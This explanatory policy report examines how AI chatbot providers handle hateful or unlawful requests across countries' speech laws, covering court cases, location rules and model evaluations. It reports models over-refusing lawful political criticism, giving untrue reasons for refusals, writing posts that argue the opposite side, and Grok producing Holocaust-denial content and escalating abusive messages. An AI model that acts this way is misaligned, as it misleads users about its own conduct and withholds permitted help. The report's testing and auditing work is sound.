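Counterspeech treats users as people who can hear an argument and make up their own minds, as Scanlon's listeners would want. But it also means the company takes a side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive AI could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A model that rebuts every demand for lower immigration but never a demand for higher immigration would tilt the debate even if no one at the company intended it.

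Refusing also means taking a side, since it treats some opinions as unfit to write. It is less active than counterspeech, because the model doesn't try to change the user's mind. A company that wants to limit its influence could therefore prefer a short refusal to a long rebuttal, even though the refusal gives the user less.

The provider can reduce the problem by treating facts and values differently. It has good reason to correct a false claim about Auschwitz without being asked, because the evidence doesn't depend on the company's politics. On whether a country should admit more immigrants, the model can offer arguments only to users who want them. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this would lose little persuasive effect, since most of the effect came from facts and reasoning. It would also reduce the risk of conflict with American agencies, which may test models for "unsolicited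 ideological content".

The advantage of refusal is that neither the company nor its model writes the hateful text. This matters most for a company committed to equal standing, which doesn't want its product to produce attacks on people who also use it. But a refusal alone gives the user no reason to think differently, and it may send them to a chatbot with fewer rules. The company can reduce that risk by having the model refuse politely and help with whatever part of the user's aim the rule allows, such as drafting a letter to a legislator. The risk is a poor argument for writing the post, because it would justify writing anything that some competitor is willing to write.

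### When a rebuttal does not cure the text

If a model wrote Request A's denial essay in full and added a careful refutation, the user could delete the refutation and publish the essay. A French prosecutor would then have the same case as if the model had never written the refutation. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec reflects this risk by stating that a disclaimer doesn't make propaganda acceptable.

Publishing a refutation with the essay would help only if it changed what the publication does as a whole. Jersild won in Strasbourg because his programme as a whole set out to expose the racist gang he interviewed. Three persuasive pages of denial followed by one sentence of disagreement would be much harder to defend. It would be safer to quote each false claim briefly and answer it immediately, so that anyone who removes the answers is left with fragments instead of an essay.

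Request B can't be repaired in the same way, because the post would still make a demand whatever facts were added. The post would probably be a crime in India, and a paragraph in the chat about the value of tolerance would not protect a user who published the post. If the provider wants to avoid helping with an unlawful post, the model has to decline or write a different one.

Counterspeech from a chatbot with a public account carries a further risk because it is also published. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning about Grok, the company that runs the account adopts the chatbot's statements as its own. If the chatbot answers a hateful post by wrongly calling its author a convicted Holocaust denier, the author could bring a legal claim against the company. Public rebuttals should therefore address what the post says and avoid allegations about its author.

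## Serving countries with different speech laws

If a user in Ohio and a user in Lyon both ask for Request A's Holocaust-denial essay to publish, the provider has to decide whether to give both the same answer and, if so, which country's law to follow.

### Five designs

| Design | What the model follows | Request A, if the provider is American |
|---|---|---|
| **Strictest law everywhere** | Every country's bans, for every user | Refuses both users |
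| **Home law everywhere** | The bans of the provider's own country | May write it for both |
| **International human rights standard** | Limits drawn from treaties, for every user | Depends on which human rights body the provider follows |
| **Rules that vary with location** | The law of the place where the user is | May write it in Ohio, refuses in Lyon |
| **Choice by deployer or user** | Settings they choose, above a minimum that the provider fixes | Depends on the setting |

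The home-law design gives an American provider very little guidance, because American law lets it fulfill or refuse any of the four requests. A French or German provider would get much more guidance from its home law, but it would also be applying that law to users in other countries.

Since most hate speech laws punish publication, the comparison below counts a request as banned in a country if publishing the text there would be illegal.

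### When one rule can satisfy every country

A provider can apply a single rule worldwide and obey every country's law only if no country requires the model to answer a request that another country forbids it to answer. If such a request exists, answering it breaks one country's law and refusing it breaks another's. Otherwise, the model can comply everywhere by refusing every request that at least one country forbids it to answer and answering the rest.

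Laws forbid a lot of hateful text but require companies to produce almost none. American law lets a company decline to produce lawful opinions, and no French law obliges anyone to write what an American may publish. US federal purchasing terms come closest to a duty to answer, but they apply only to what the government buys.

American officials have begun to question whether companies may use this freedom to apply foreign bans to Americans. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. He warned that applying foreign speech rules to consumers outside the foreign country "might be an unfair practice", and that hiding the reason for such a policy might deceive customers. He also suspected that foreign governments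 were counting on companies to adopt uniform policies because these are simpler to run. According to the FTC's press release, the recipients included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X.

The chairman's letter lacks the force of a court ruling, and it uses "might" and "may" throughout. But if courts accepted its theory, the strictest-law design would become unlawful for American users, and no single rule could satisfy every country's law. Much would then depend on why a company refuses a request. A provider that refuses Request A because its own policy forbids genocide denial is not applying French law, even though the user in Ohio gets the same refusal either way.

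The FTC returned to the subject in July 2026. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The company may be able to avoid this by describing the model's aims truthfully. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported afterwards that the agency had given no date for a final version. Because the proposal concerns accuracy, it is unlikely to require a model to write a false essay about Auschwitz, but it gives providers another reason to disclose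 which refusals are made to comply with a law.

### What the strictest rule costs

Obeying every country's bans is mostly possible, but it means refusing many requests that are lawful where the user lives. In an invented example, users in each of three countries send the same 1,000 different requests, for 3,000 in all. Country X bans 5 of the 1,000, Y bans 40 and Z bans 60. Some bans overlap, so 85 of the 1,000 are banned in at least one country.

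Under the strictest rule, the model refuses 85 requests from each country, 255 in total. The three countries' laws account for only 5 + 40 + 60 = 105 of these refusals. The other 150 are needless, in the sense that the user's own country did not ban the request: 80 in X, 45 in Y and 25 in Z.

The alternatives are easier to compare if X's five bans are ones that all three countries share, such as direct incitement to murder.

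| Rule | Needless refusals in 3,000 | Unlawful replies in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest law everywhere | 150 | 0 |
| X's law everywhere | 0 | 90 |
| Y's law everywhere | 60 | 45 |
| Z's law everywhere | 100 | 25 |
| Each user's own law, with no mistakes about location | 0 | 0 |

Under the strictest rule, each new country the provider enters can increase needless refusals elsewhere but can never reduce them. Users in X, the most permissive country, lose the most because they get 85 refusals when their own law requires only five. A company committed to tolerance as restraint therefore could not adopt this rule without giving up that commitment.

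Even a company committed to equal standing has reason not to apply foreign speech bans worldwide, because many of them protect rulers and doctrines instead of vulnerable groups. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output after the authorities said that the chatbot had insulted President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* describes a later order that had even less to do with hate speech. An Istanbul court blocked news reports and posts about alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister and his wife, along with content generated by Grok. A chatbot that obeyed such orders worldwide would refuse to help a journalist in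 Ohio with a lawful story about a Turkish politician.

The July order covered 50 posts. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* reports that X deleted some of them, which removed them for readers everywhere, and made the others inaccessible only within Turkey. In September a court ordered a block on Grok's whole account, but X had not carried it out when Bianet published its report.

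### Relying on home law

An American company that prefers its home law can cite the French case against Yahoo. In April 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism league, and France's union of Jewish students sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could reach Nazi objects on its American auction site. The court ordered Yahoo to block access from France to the auctions and to any site that defended Nazism or contested Nazi crimes. In November it gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

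Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable, and the judge agreed. EDRi's *French anti-hate groups win case against Yahoo* quotes the judge's reasoning that France may regulate speech in France, but an American court may not enforce an order that violates American protections. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that ruling in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), when six of eleven judges voted to dismiss the case. Three of the six thought it premature, and the other three thought the California court had no jurisdiction over the French groups. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the First Amendment blocks such orders.

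Judge William Fletcher wrote that the French orders did not require Yahoo to restrict Americans' access, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes in *Court throws out Yahoo case over French web restrictions*. In early 2001, Yahoo still barred items that could promote or glorify hateful and violent groups from auctions on its American site. It said its reasons were independent of the French case. Outsiders cannot check that, but the ban applied to American collectors whatever the reason.

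Congress has since given companies firmer protection through the SPEECH Act of 2010, which bars American courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that punish speech protected by American law. Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act* supports two bills, GRANITE and HOMEFRONT, that would extend this to any foreign order against speech that the First Amendment protects. Both would also let Americans sue the foreign government, under GRANITE as soon as it served an order and under HOMEFRONT only after a foreign court had imposed a punishment.

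These protections apply only in American courts. They can't stop French prosecutors from searching an office in Paris, as they did at X, or a foreign regulator from fining a company that earns revenue in its country. Following home law everywhere is therefore safer for a small provider with no staff or assets abroad than for one that sells subscriptions across Europe.

### How far a European order can reach

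A provider that wants to apply each country's law only in that country needs courts to accept this. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, partly accepted it in two decisions nine days apart.

In the first case, France's data protection authority, CNIL, wanted Google to remove certain links from every version of its search engine at the request of the people they concerned. Google offered to hide the links from anyone whose IP address appeared to be in the requester's country. CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000, as 5RB's *Google v CNIL* recounts. The CJEU's *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019) held that EU law required Google to remove the links from its versions for all the member states, but not from its versions for other countries. Google also had to prevent people in the EU from reaching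 the links through a non-EU version, or at least "seriously discourage" them.

That phrase is encouraging for providers because it allows for the fact that some users will get around location controls. The geographical part of the ruling applies less well to hate speech. The judges wanted consistent protection throughout the EU under a shared privacy law, whereas member states still define much of hate speech for themselves. The decision does not imply that France's denial offence should govern a chatbot's answers in the other 26 countries.

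The second case began when a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' policy on refugees and added a comment about the politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek that the Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. Facebook first disabled access to the post in Austria, according to Stones Law's *National courts can order worldwide takedown says CJEU in case against Facebook*. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide if it takes account of international law. Facebook replied that the ruling undermined the principle that one country may not impose its speech laws on another, as IPWatchdog's *National Courts Can Order Worldwide Takedown, Says CJEU in Case Against Facebook* (2019) reports.

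Neither decision requires worldwide removal, but the CNIL ruling lets a national authority order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Each such order would apply the strictest-law design to one piece of content, and an American court might refuse to enforce it.

Orders of this kind are easier to apply to stored posts than to generated text. The CJEU allowed a court to cover "equivalent" comments only if their message is essentially unchanged, they contain elements that the order specifies, and the company does not have to make its own assessment. An order to stop a model from repeating one false accusation about one person could meet these conditions. An order against Holocaust denial in general could not easily meet them, because the model writes new text each time and somebody has to judge whether it denies the Holocaust. The decision also concerned companies that host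 other people's content, and it is disputed whether a chatbot's provider is one.

### Finding out where the user is

Rules that vary with location produced no errors in the invented example because the provider always knew where its users were, but real providers sometimes get this wrong. Suppose that Y bans everything X bans, plus another 35 of every 1,000 requests. If the provider wrongly places 4% of Y's users in X, it sends 0.04 × 35 = 1.4 unlawful replies for every 1,000 requests from Y. If it instead places 4% of X's users in Y, it makes 1.4 needless refusals for every 1,000 requests from X.

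If the provider instead notices that it can't locate those users from Y and applies the strictest rule to them, it would send no unlawful replies, but Y's users would get 0.04 × 45 = 1.8 needless refusals per 1,000. A company committed to restraint may prefer the unlawful replies if the penalties are bearable, though its lawyers will probably prefer the refusals.

In 2000, Yahoo told the Paris court that it was technically unable to comply fully, so the court appointed three experts. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France by IP address, and noted that it already used such data to show French advertisements. Two of them thought that asking people who wanted Nazi items to declare their nationality would raise the total to nearly 90%, but the third doubted that so many would answer truthfully. If unidentified users in Y had received X's rule, identifying 70%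 of users would have left 10.5 unlawful replies per 1,000, and identifying 90% would have left 3.5.

The experts could not recommend such an extra measure for sites that denied the Holocaust, because nobody had specified precisely enough which sites were the problem. A chatbot's provider has the same difficulty, because even if it knows for certain that a user is in Lyon, it still needs a rule that distinguishes an essay denying the Holocaust from a historian's question.

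Today a provider can combine the IP address with the country of the user's payment card, phone number or app store account, and with the device's location if the user shares it. Each signal points to the wrong country for some users. An emigrant may keep a payment card from their old country for years, and a tourist's IP address shows the country they are visiting even though they may publish only after going home. Collecting more signals also gives the provider more information about people who ask about sensitive subjects.

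Location errors may also be more common among requests for unlawful text. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user's traffic appear to come from another country, and Nazli (2025) notes in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* that VPNs are widely used in Turkey. The example's figure of 1.4 unlawful replies per 1,000 is correct only if misplaced users ask for the same things as everyone else. If half the people who made the 35 requests used a VPN to appear in X, there would be 17.5 unlawful replies per 1,000. A court might treat those replies more leniently because the users evaded a serious control, but the unlawful texts would still exist.

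The language of a request is a poor guide to the user's location. A request in French may come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, and one in English from almost anywhere. Yahoo's country sites used the local language and followed local law, but anyone in France could reach the American site by typing its address or clicking a link on the French home page. A provider can infer more about a text's readers from its language than about the user who requested it. In the Campact case, the Hamburg court treated a German post for German readers as a matter for German courts, although an American company ran the account.

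When a chatbot posts in public, the reader's location matters more than the requester's. A user in Ohio might prompt Grok to deny the Holocaust in a thread that people in Paris are reading. A rule based on the user's location would let the post through, so the provider also has to withhold it country by country, as X did with some of the posts in Turkey. The provider can do that only after someone notices the post. A private chat has no finished post to withhold, so the model has to decide before it writes.

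X announced both a uniform rule and country-specific blocking for Grok's image tool. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of women and children, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. For generating new images of that kind, it said it would block users only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW reported. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures through an edit button. The failure was in the feature X had restricted for everyone, so a uniform rule doesn't guarantee good enforcement either.

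Location rules are also morally troubling because they hold people to their local speech law, however bad it is. A critic of Thailand's king would get less help inside the country than abroad. A provider that adopts this design has to decide whether to apply every local speech law or only those it can defend.

### Choosing between laws with a human rights standard

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on a company facing conflicting demands to look for ways to honour internationally recognised human rights. The company must still follow national law, but the principles favour complying with it narrowly. If a government makes it a crime to insult the president, an AI provider could refuse only requests that the law clearly covers, and only from users in that country, while contesting the law where it can.

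The standard is clearest about insults to rulers. The UN Human Rights Committee regards laws that penalise criticism of governments as incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so a provider following the Covenant would not apply such laws to anyone outside the countries that have them.

It is less clear about hateful text. On Request A, the committee and the European Court of Human Rights disagree about banning Holocaust denial, so a provider could cite a respectable source for either answer. On Request B, the model can't observe several of the Rabat factors for identifying incitement.

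A human rights standard is therefore more useful for evaluating laws than for deciding individual requests. It can give a provider grounds to respect Germany's incitement law in Germany and to resist, or at least limit the reach of, Turkey's law against insulting its president. The provider still needs a written rule for how the model should respond to a request for a denial essay.

### Letting deployers and users choose

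A deployer often knows who its users are, while the provider has to guess. A newspaper in Munich that adds a model to its comment section knows that most of its readers are in Germany and can instruct the model to follow German law. A company that sells writing software to American novelists can allow more. Letting deployers set these rules gives the decision to somebody who has a local lawyer and will bear much of the blame. It also lets the provider offer one model with a small set of minimum rules, such as a ban on threats, and leave the rest to contracts.

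Users can also choose, at least about what the model says to them. One person may want crude jokes about their own religion, and another may never want to see a slur. Restraint is a reason to respect both choices, and equal standing is little reason not to, since each person is deciding only what they will read.

The argument weakens when the text is meant for other people. The minority in Request B has not agreed to the user's settings, and a user in Lyon cannot avoid French law by selecting "United States" from a menu. A setting for private reading should therefore not permit ready-to-publish posts.

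Providers of open-weight models have fewer options. They publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. They then cannot see who uses it or where, and cannot correct downloaded copies after a new law passes. They can train in one worldwide rule, which anyone running the model can remove with further training, or train in a minimum and leave local law to deployers. These providers need good documentation more than a location system, because a deployer in Munich has to know which refusals are already in the model.

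### Foreign restrictions that nobody chose to apply

A model may apply one country's speech restrictions in another even if its provider never designed it to. The best evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026. The Board is a group of experts who make binding decisions on what Facebook, Instagram and Threads should allow. Meta funds it through an independent trust but had no part in this research.

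In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked about authorities in five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place there were four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Seven prompts covered three kinds of request:

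- Critical material, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical poem.
- Yes-or-no opinions on whether the target was doing a good job and whether there were good reasons to support or protest against it.
- Material about violence, in the form of a theoretical justification and a violent satire.

The researchers sent every prompt five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia to computers mostly in the United States. They switched off the cloud companies' optional safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. Technical failures left them with 13,524 replies, which software sorted into refusals and answers. A poem that contained no criticism counted as a refusal. On a separate sample, the software's labels matched human reviewers' labels 97% of the time.

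On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive governments and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the figures for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
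| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap is evidently avoidable, since three of these models hardly show one. GPT-5.2 was even-handed but not permissive, refusing nearly a quarter of the requests about each group. Google's two models behaved very differently, so a company's general attitude to speech can't fully explain the gap.

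Most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems, which suggests that the prospect of public action made them more likely to refuse. For the other kinds of request, a country's speech law did not significantly affect how often they refused. They declined 41% of requests for opinions about each group of governments and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, and also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. The second result often reflected concern for the user rather than sympathy for autocrats. Of 232 answers against protesting in restrictive countries, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries. The concern was misplaced for someone in Australia, where such a protest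 would be legal.

The Board does not claim to know what causes the difference in refusals. The models may have absorbed associations from their training data, learned caution in later training, or followed deliberate restrictions. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor thinks that inadequate checking could explain many of the effects. Taiwan's results suggest that law is not the only cause. Its speech law is permissive, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mostly because of Anthropic's models. Perhaps those models react to political sensitivity, which often accompanies restrictive law but can exist without it.

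The study has other limits. Ten places are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were clear cases. They tested models directly, without the instructions and filters of a consumer chatbot, and model versions change quickly. Every request came from Australia in English, so the results can't show whether a model treats users in Bangkok or Thai speakers differently.

The results are even weaker evidence about hate speech. A flyer against the Saudi government attacks people who hold power, which international law strongly protects. Request B attacks people for their religion, and international law requires states to prohibit some forms of that speech. The study therefore doesn't show that models apply French or German hate speech law to Americans, or that it would be wrong if they did. But it shows that a model's refusals can vary with the country named in a request, even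 when the user is somewhere else. A provider that has chosen location rules can't assume that its model will follow them just because they are in its policy.

The open-weight models DeepSeek and Llama ran on other companies' cloud services and still refused more requests about restrictive governments. Moving a model to a new host doesn't remove behavior it learned in training.

### Telling users which law caused a refusal

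The models' explanations for their refusals were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, and wrote in one refusal that it could not produce such material about any political leader. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not criticise the king of Thailand or violate laws against insulting him, although Thai law did not apply to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that such statements do not reliably explain why a model behaved as it did, however confident they sound.

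It recommends that companies tell users clearly and specifically when a legal restriction has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, naming the jurisdiction and the restriction. It recommends the same openness about company policy, formal government requests and informal pressure. It also recommends that companies tell deployers about these influences in the model's documentation, and publish how they respond to government demands that conflict with human rights law.

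To follow this advice, a provider needs a rule or filter that records why it blocked a request, so that the notice gives the actual reason. Asking the model why it refused won't do. For Request A in Lyon, the notice might read: "French law prohibits publicly denying Nazi crimes against humanity, so this service does not write such essays for users in France." If the company's own policy would have stopped the essay anyway, the notice should give that reason instead, because blaming French law would lead the user to think the company would write it elsewhere.

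A specific notice also helps to correct mistakes about location. A user in Geneva who is told about French law can see at once that the system has their location wrong, while one who reads only "I can't help with that" will probably think the request was the problem. People in France can learn from the notice that a VPN might get them the essay, but those determined to get it have probably already thought of using one.

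Some governments will object to the notice itself. The Cato Institute accuses Brazilian authorities of demanding secret takedowns under threat of a ban. A provider under such an order might be unable to disclose the order, but it could still publish in advance, for every country, a list of the laws it applies to its model and the kinds of request each law affects.

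## Testing whether a model follows the policy fairly

A provider can write a careful rule on hateful text and still release a model that enforces it for one religion but not another, or in English but not in Latvian. To check for this, the provider or an outside auditor has to send the model many requests and compare the replies with what the policy and the law allow.

### How to build a test

1. Write one set of requests that are offensive but lawful, such as Request C's debate summary, and another that would be unlawful to publish in at least one country, such as Request A's Holocaust-denial essay. Mark each request with the countries that ban it and with whether the provider's policy allows it.
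2. Pair the requests, so that the two prompts in a pair differ only in the group or viewpoint they name.
3. Send every prompt several times, in each language the product supports and from each country where its rules differ.
4. Sort the replies by type, from bare refusal to plain compliance.
5. Have lawyers from each country check a sample of the replies.

The first step needs both marks because a refusal can be lawful, consistent with the policy and still unwelcome. If a provider's policy forbids Request B, the demand to expel a religious minority, a model that refuses it in Ohio is working as intended. A tester who objects to that refusal is criticising the policy, so retraining the model to follow the policy better won't resolve the objection.

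*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) opens with a pair of requests in which a model declines to write stereotypes about Mexicans but lists some about the French. Pairs make small biases easier to detect than unrelated prompts do. Suppose a tester sends 200 pairs that swap Muslims and Christians, and the model treats both requests alike in 176 of them. In 18 pairs it refuses only the request about Muslims, and in 6 only the one about Christians, so the refusal rates differ by 12/200, or 6 points. An even-handed model would split those 24 pairs roughly in half, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. If the tester instead used two unrelated sets of 200 prompts and found refusal rates of 10% and 16%, the same 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the tester could easily miss the bias.

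Unequal treatment is sometimes justified. A demand that Jews leave Germany has a history that the same demand about Methodists lacks, and English law protects Jews more strongly than Muslims against insulting words. The tester therefore has to check each pair against the written policy. OpenAI's examples protect majorities as well as minorities, so a gap in how its model treats Muslims and Christians would count against the model.

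The third step works only if the tester changes one thing at a time. The Oversight Board, for example, varied the country named in a request but not the user's location. A tester who switches to Turkish, a Turkish internet address and a Turkish politician all at once cannot tell which one changed the reply.

### Replies that a refusal count misses

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) divides refusals into three kinds. An error refusal is a failure message from the software, a canned refusal is a preset text, and a generated refusal is one the model writes itself. The first two usually come from a filter and the third from training, so a provider can use the distinction to decide where to look for the fault. Some generated refusals were harmless, though, because they only stated that the model did not know the politician it was asked about. Gemini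 refused more often with its default safety filters than with the adjustable ones off, which is a good reason to test the product people use.

A model can also appear to comply with a request while arguing the other side. For the report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned news headlines into opinion questions on 19 issues. They asked models for social media posts that answered each question yes and posts that answered it no, and had GPT-4o check which side each post took. No model refused a request. But when asked for a post answering no, GPT and DeepSeek each wrote one answering yes 22% of the time. When asked for a post answering yes, GPT wrote one answering no 11% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time.

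Counting only refusals would have given both models a perfect score. Some of the switches may be mistakes, since a post arguing for "no" is easy to get wrong, but the user still gets the wrong post.

Software can sort thousands of replies by type, but a lawyer is better placed to decide whether a German court would treat a particular essay as denial. The lawyer should judge each reply twice, once as a private answer and once as if the user had published it, because the law often treats the two differently. Two lawyers per country should work separately, since their disagreements would show where the law is unclear. A random sample may contain almost no unlawful text, so the provider should add replies from the unlawful set.

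### The free-speech tests of 2024 and 2025

The Future of Free Speech, an organization that defends free expression, tests whether models refuse too much. In February 2024, the chatbots it tested refused more than 40% of its prompts. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test between 26 August and 10 September 2025, sending 64 prompts to each of eight models. They left out anything illegal and chose subjects that people still argue about, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. They requested arguments in 24 of the prompts and a Facebook post in the other 40.

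This time the models refused about 17% of the prompts overall, and all except Alibaba's Qwen3 answered at least 73%. Among the three companies with models in both rounds, the share of prompts answered rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The researchers added prompts between rounds, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Overall ranking score | Arguments answered | Facebook posts answered | All prompts answered |
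|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 65.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 4 | 57.9% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.9% | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, and every refusal concerned a subject that is sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs.

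The ranking in the second column measures much more than the models' replies. The researchers answered 27 questions about each company and its model, for a maximum of 66 points:

- 16 points for the prompt test.
- 16 for the terms and policies.
- 10 for helping users, for example by supporting more languages or teaching AI literacy.
- 8 for training and evaluation.
- 6 for a public commitment to free speech.
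- 6 for transparency towards users.
- 4 for openness, such as publishing the model's weights.

Mistral's model therefore finished sixth despite answering 95% of the prompts. Grok's lead depended heavily on xAI's score of 11 for its terms and policies. The next best company scored 7, and OpenAI scored 4. xAI probably scored so high because it had no rules on hate speech or disinformation for the researchers to mark down. Grok would have come fifth if xAI had scored 4, as OpenAI did. The prompt results are a better guide than the ranking for readers who think a company should have a written hate speech rule.

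The prompt results have their own limits, starting with the number of prompts. For a refusal rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 64 prompts and a 10% refusal rate, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/64) ≈ 7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 17%. GPT-5 answered 51 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 47, too small a difference to show that GPT-5 is more permissive. Grok answered all 64, but it could still refuse nearly 5% of similar requests. A tester would need about 860 prompts to reduce the margin to 2 points at a 10% refusal rate.

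The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of all the requests of interest. The researchers chose them by consensus, sent each one once, and used only English, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Sending one prompt ten times shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't replace testing nine more subjects.

They also accessed the models through programming interfaces rather than the consumer chatbots. They checked 12 prompts per model by hand in the chatbots and found no significant difference, but so few prompts would reveal only a large difference.

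### Grok's results in Germany

In May 2026 jugendschutz.net, a German child-protection body funded mainly by German public authorities and the European Union, published a very different account of Grok. It has a legal mandate to protect minors online, so its testers look for material that could harm a child or get one into legal trouble. Its report, *Grok* (2026), describes tests from early 2026 of both the standalone service and the version built into X.

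Grok generated images containing swastikas and SS runes, sometimes without an explicit request for them. It drew a classroom with an Auschwitz-denial slogan on the board. It also compiled a list of 20 posts on X that denied or played down the Holocaust, with almost no warning or historical context. In a fictional scenario about bullying in a school group chat, it wrote degrading messages, offered to make them worse, and eventually described rape and murder. ChatGPT and Gemini refused the bullying request.

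The testers got the same escalation in three runs on each version of Grok, so it was not a one-time accident. But they published examples without a failure rate, so readers can't tell from the report how often Grok produces such material.

Changes to Grok explain part of the contrast with its first place in 2025. jugendschutz.net had tried some of the same requests the previous summer. In June 2025 Grok drew an SS officer without prohibited symbols, and in August, the month the free-speech test began, it refused to compile the list of denialist posts. By early 2026 it included the prohibited symbols and compiled the list. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, an index that draws partly on European human rights case law, also scores Grok versions differently, giving Grok 4.1 Fast 66 points out of 100 and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent 60.

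The choice of prompts explains more of the difference between the two tests' results. The free-speech test excluded illegal content and used only text, so Grok's perfect record there doesn't show how it handles swastikas or Holocaust denial. A model could pass both tests by writing every lawful political post and refusing to produce prohibited symbols.

Different meanings of tolerance account for the rest, and matter most when testers grade a reply. jugendschutz.net accepts that generating such images or denial is not necessarily illegal if nobody spreads it publicly, but it objects to the lack of commentary because a young user may conclude that the material is harmless. A company committed to restraint could reasonably call the same private image a success, at least when the user is an adult. The two positions disagree less about the bullying messages, since even the sample restraint rule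 forbids abusing an identifiable private person.

### The Anti-Defamation League's index

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation founded in 1913 to stop the defamation of Jewish people, tests whether models recognise and counter antisemitism and extremism. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025. Human and AI evaluators assessed the chats, which included survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images.

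Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists all six scores. They run in almost exactly the opposite order to the results of the free-speech prompt test:

| Company's model | Free-speech prompts answered | ADL score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 21 |
| Meta | 95% | 31 |
| Google | 91% | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 80% | 50 |
| OpenAI | 80% | 57 |
| Anthropic | 73% | 80 |

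If the two tests were unrelated, the order would reverse this neatly about once in 360 times. Both tests took place within the same three months, so model updates are a weak explanation, though the two groups may not have used identical versions.

Differences in scoring explain much of the reversal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave a model credit for writing what the user asked for, while ADL gave credit for identifying a harmful claim and refuting it. A model could in principle do well on both tests, because Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues still counted a reply as an answer if it included counterarguments, but none of the six did. The models that complied most readily seem also to have challenged the user least, although six models are too few to prove a general rule.

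Models scored worst on document summaries in the ADL index. They lost credit when they set out arguments for a hateful theory, such as the claim that Jews control the financial system, without calling it harmful or adding counterarguments. That standard is sound for a false claim about who owns the banks, but it would be a poor one for the debate summary in Request C.

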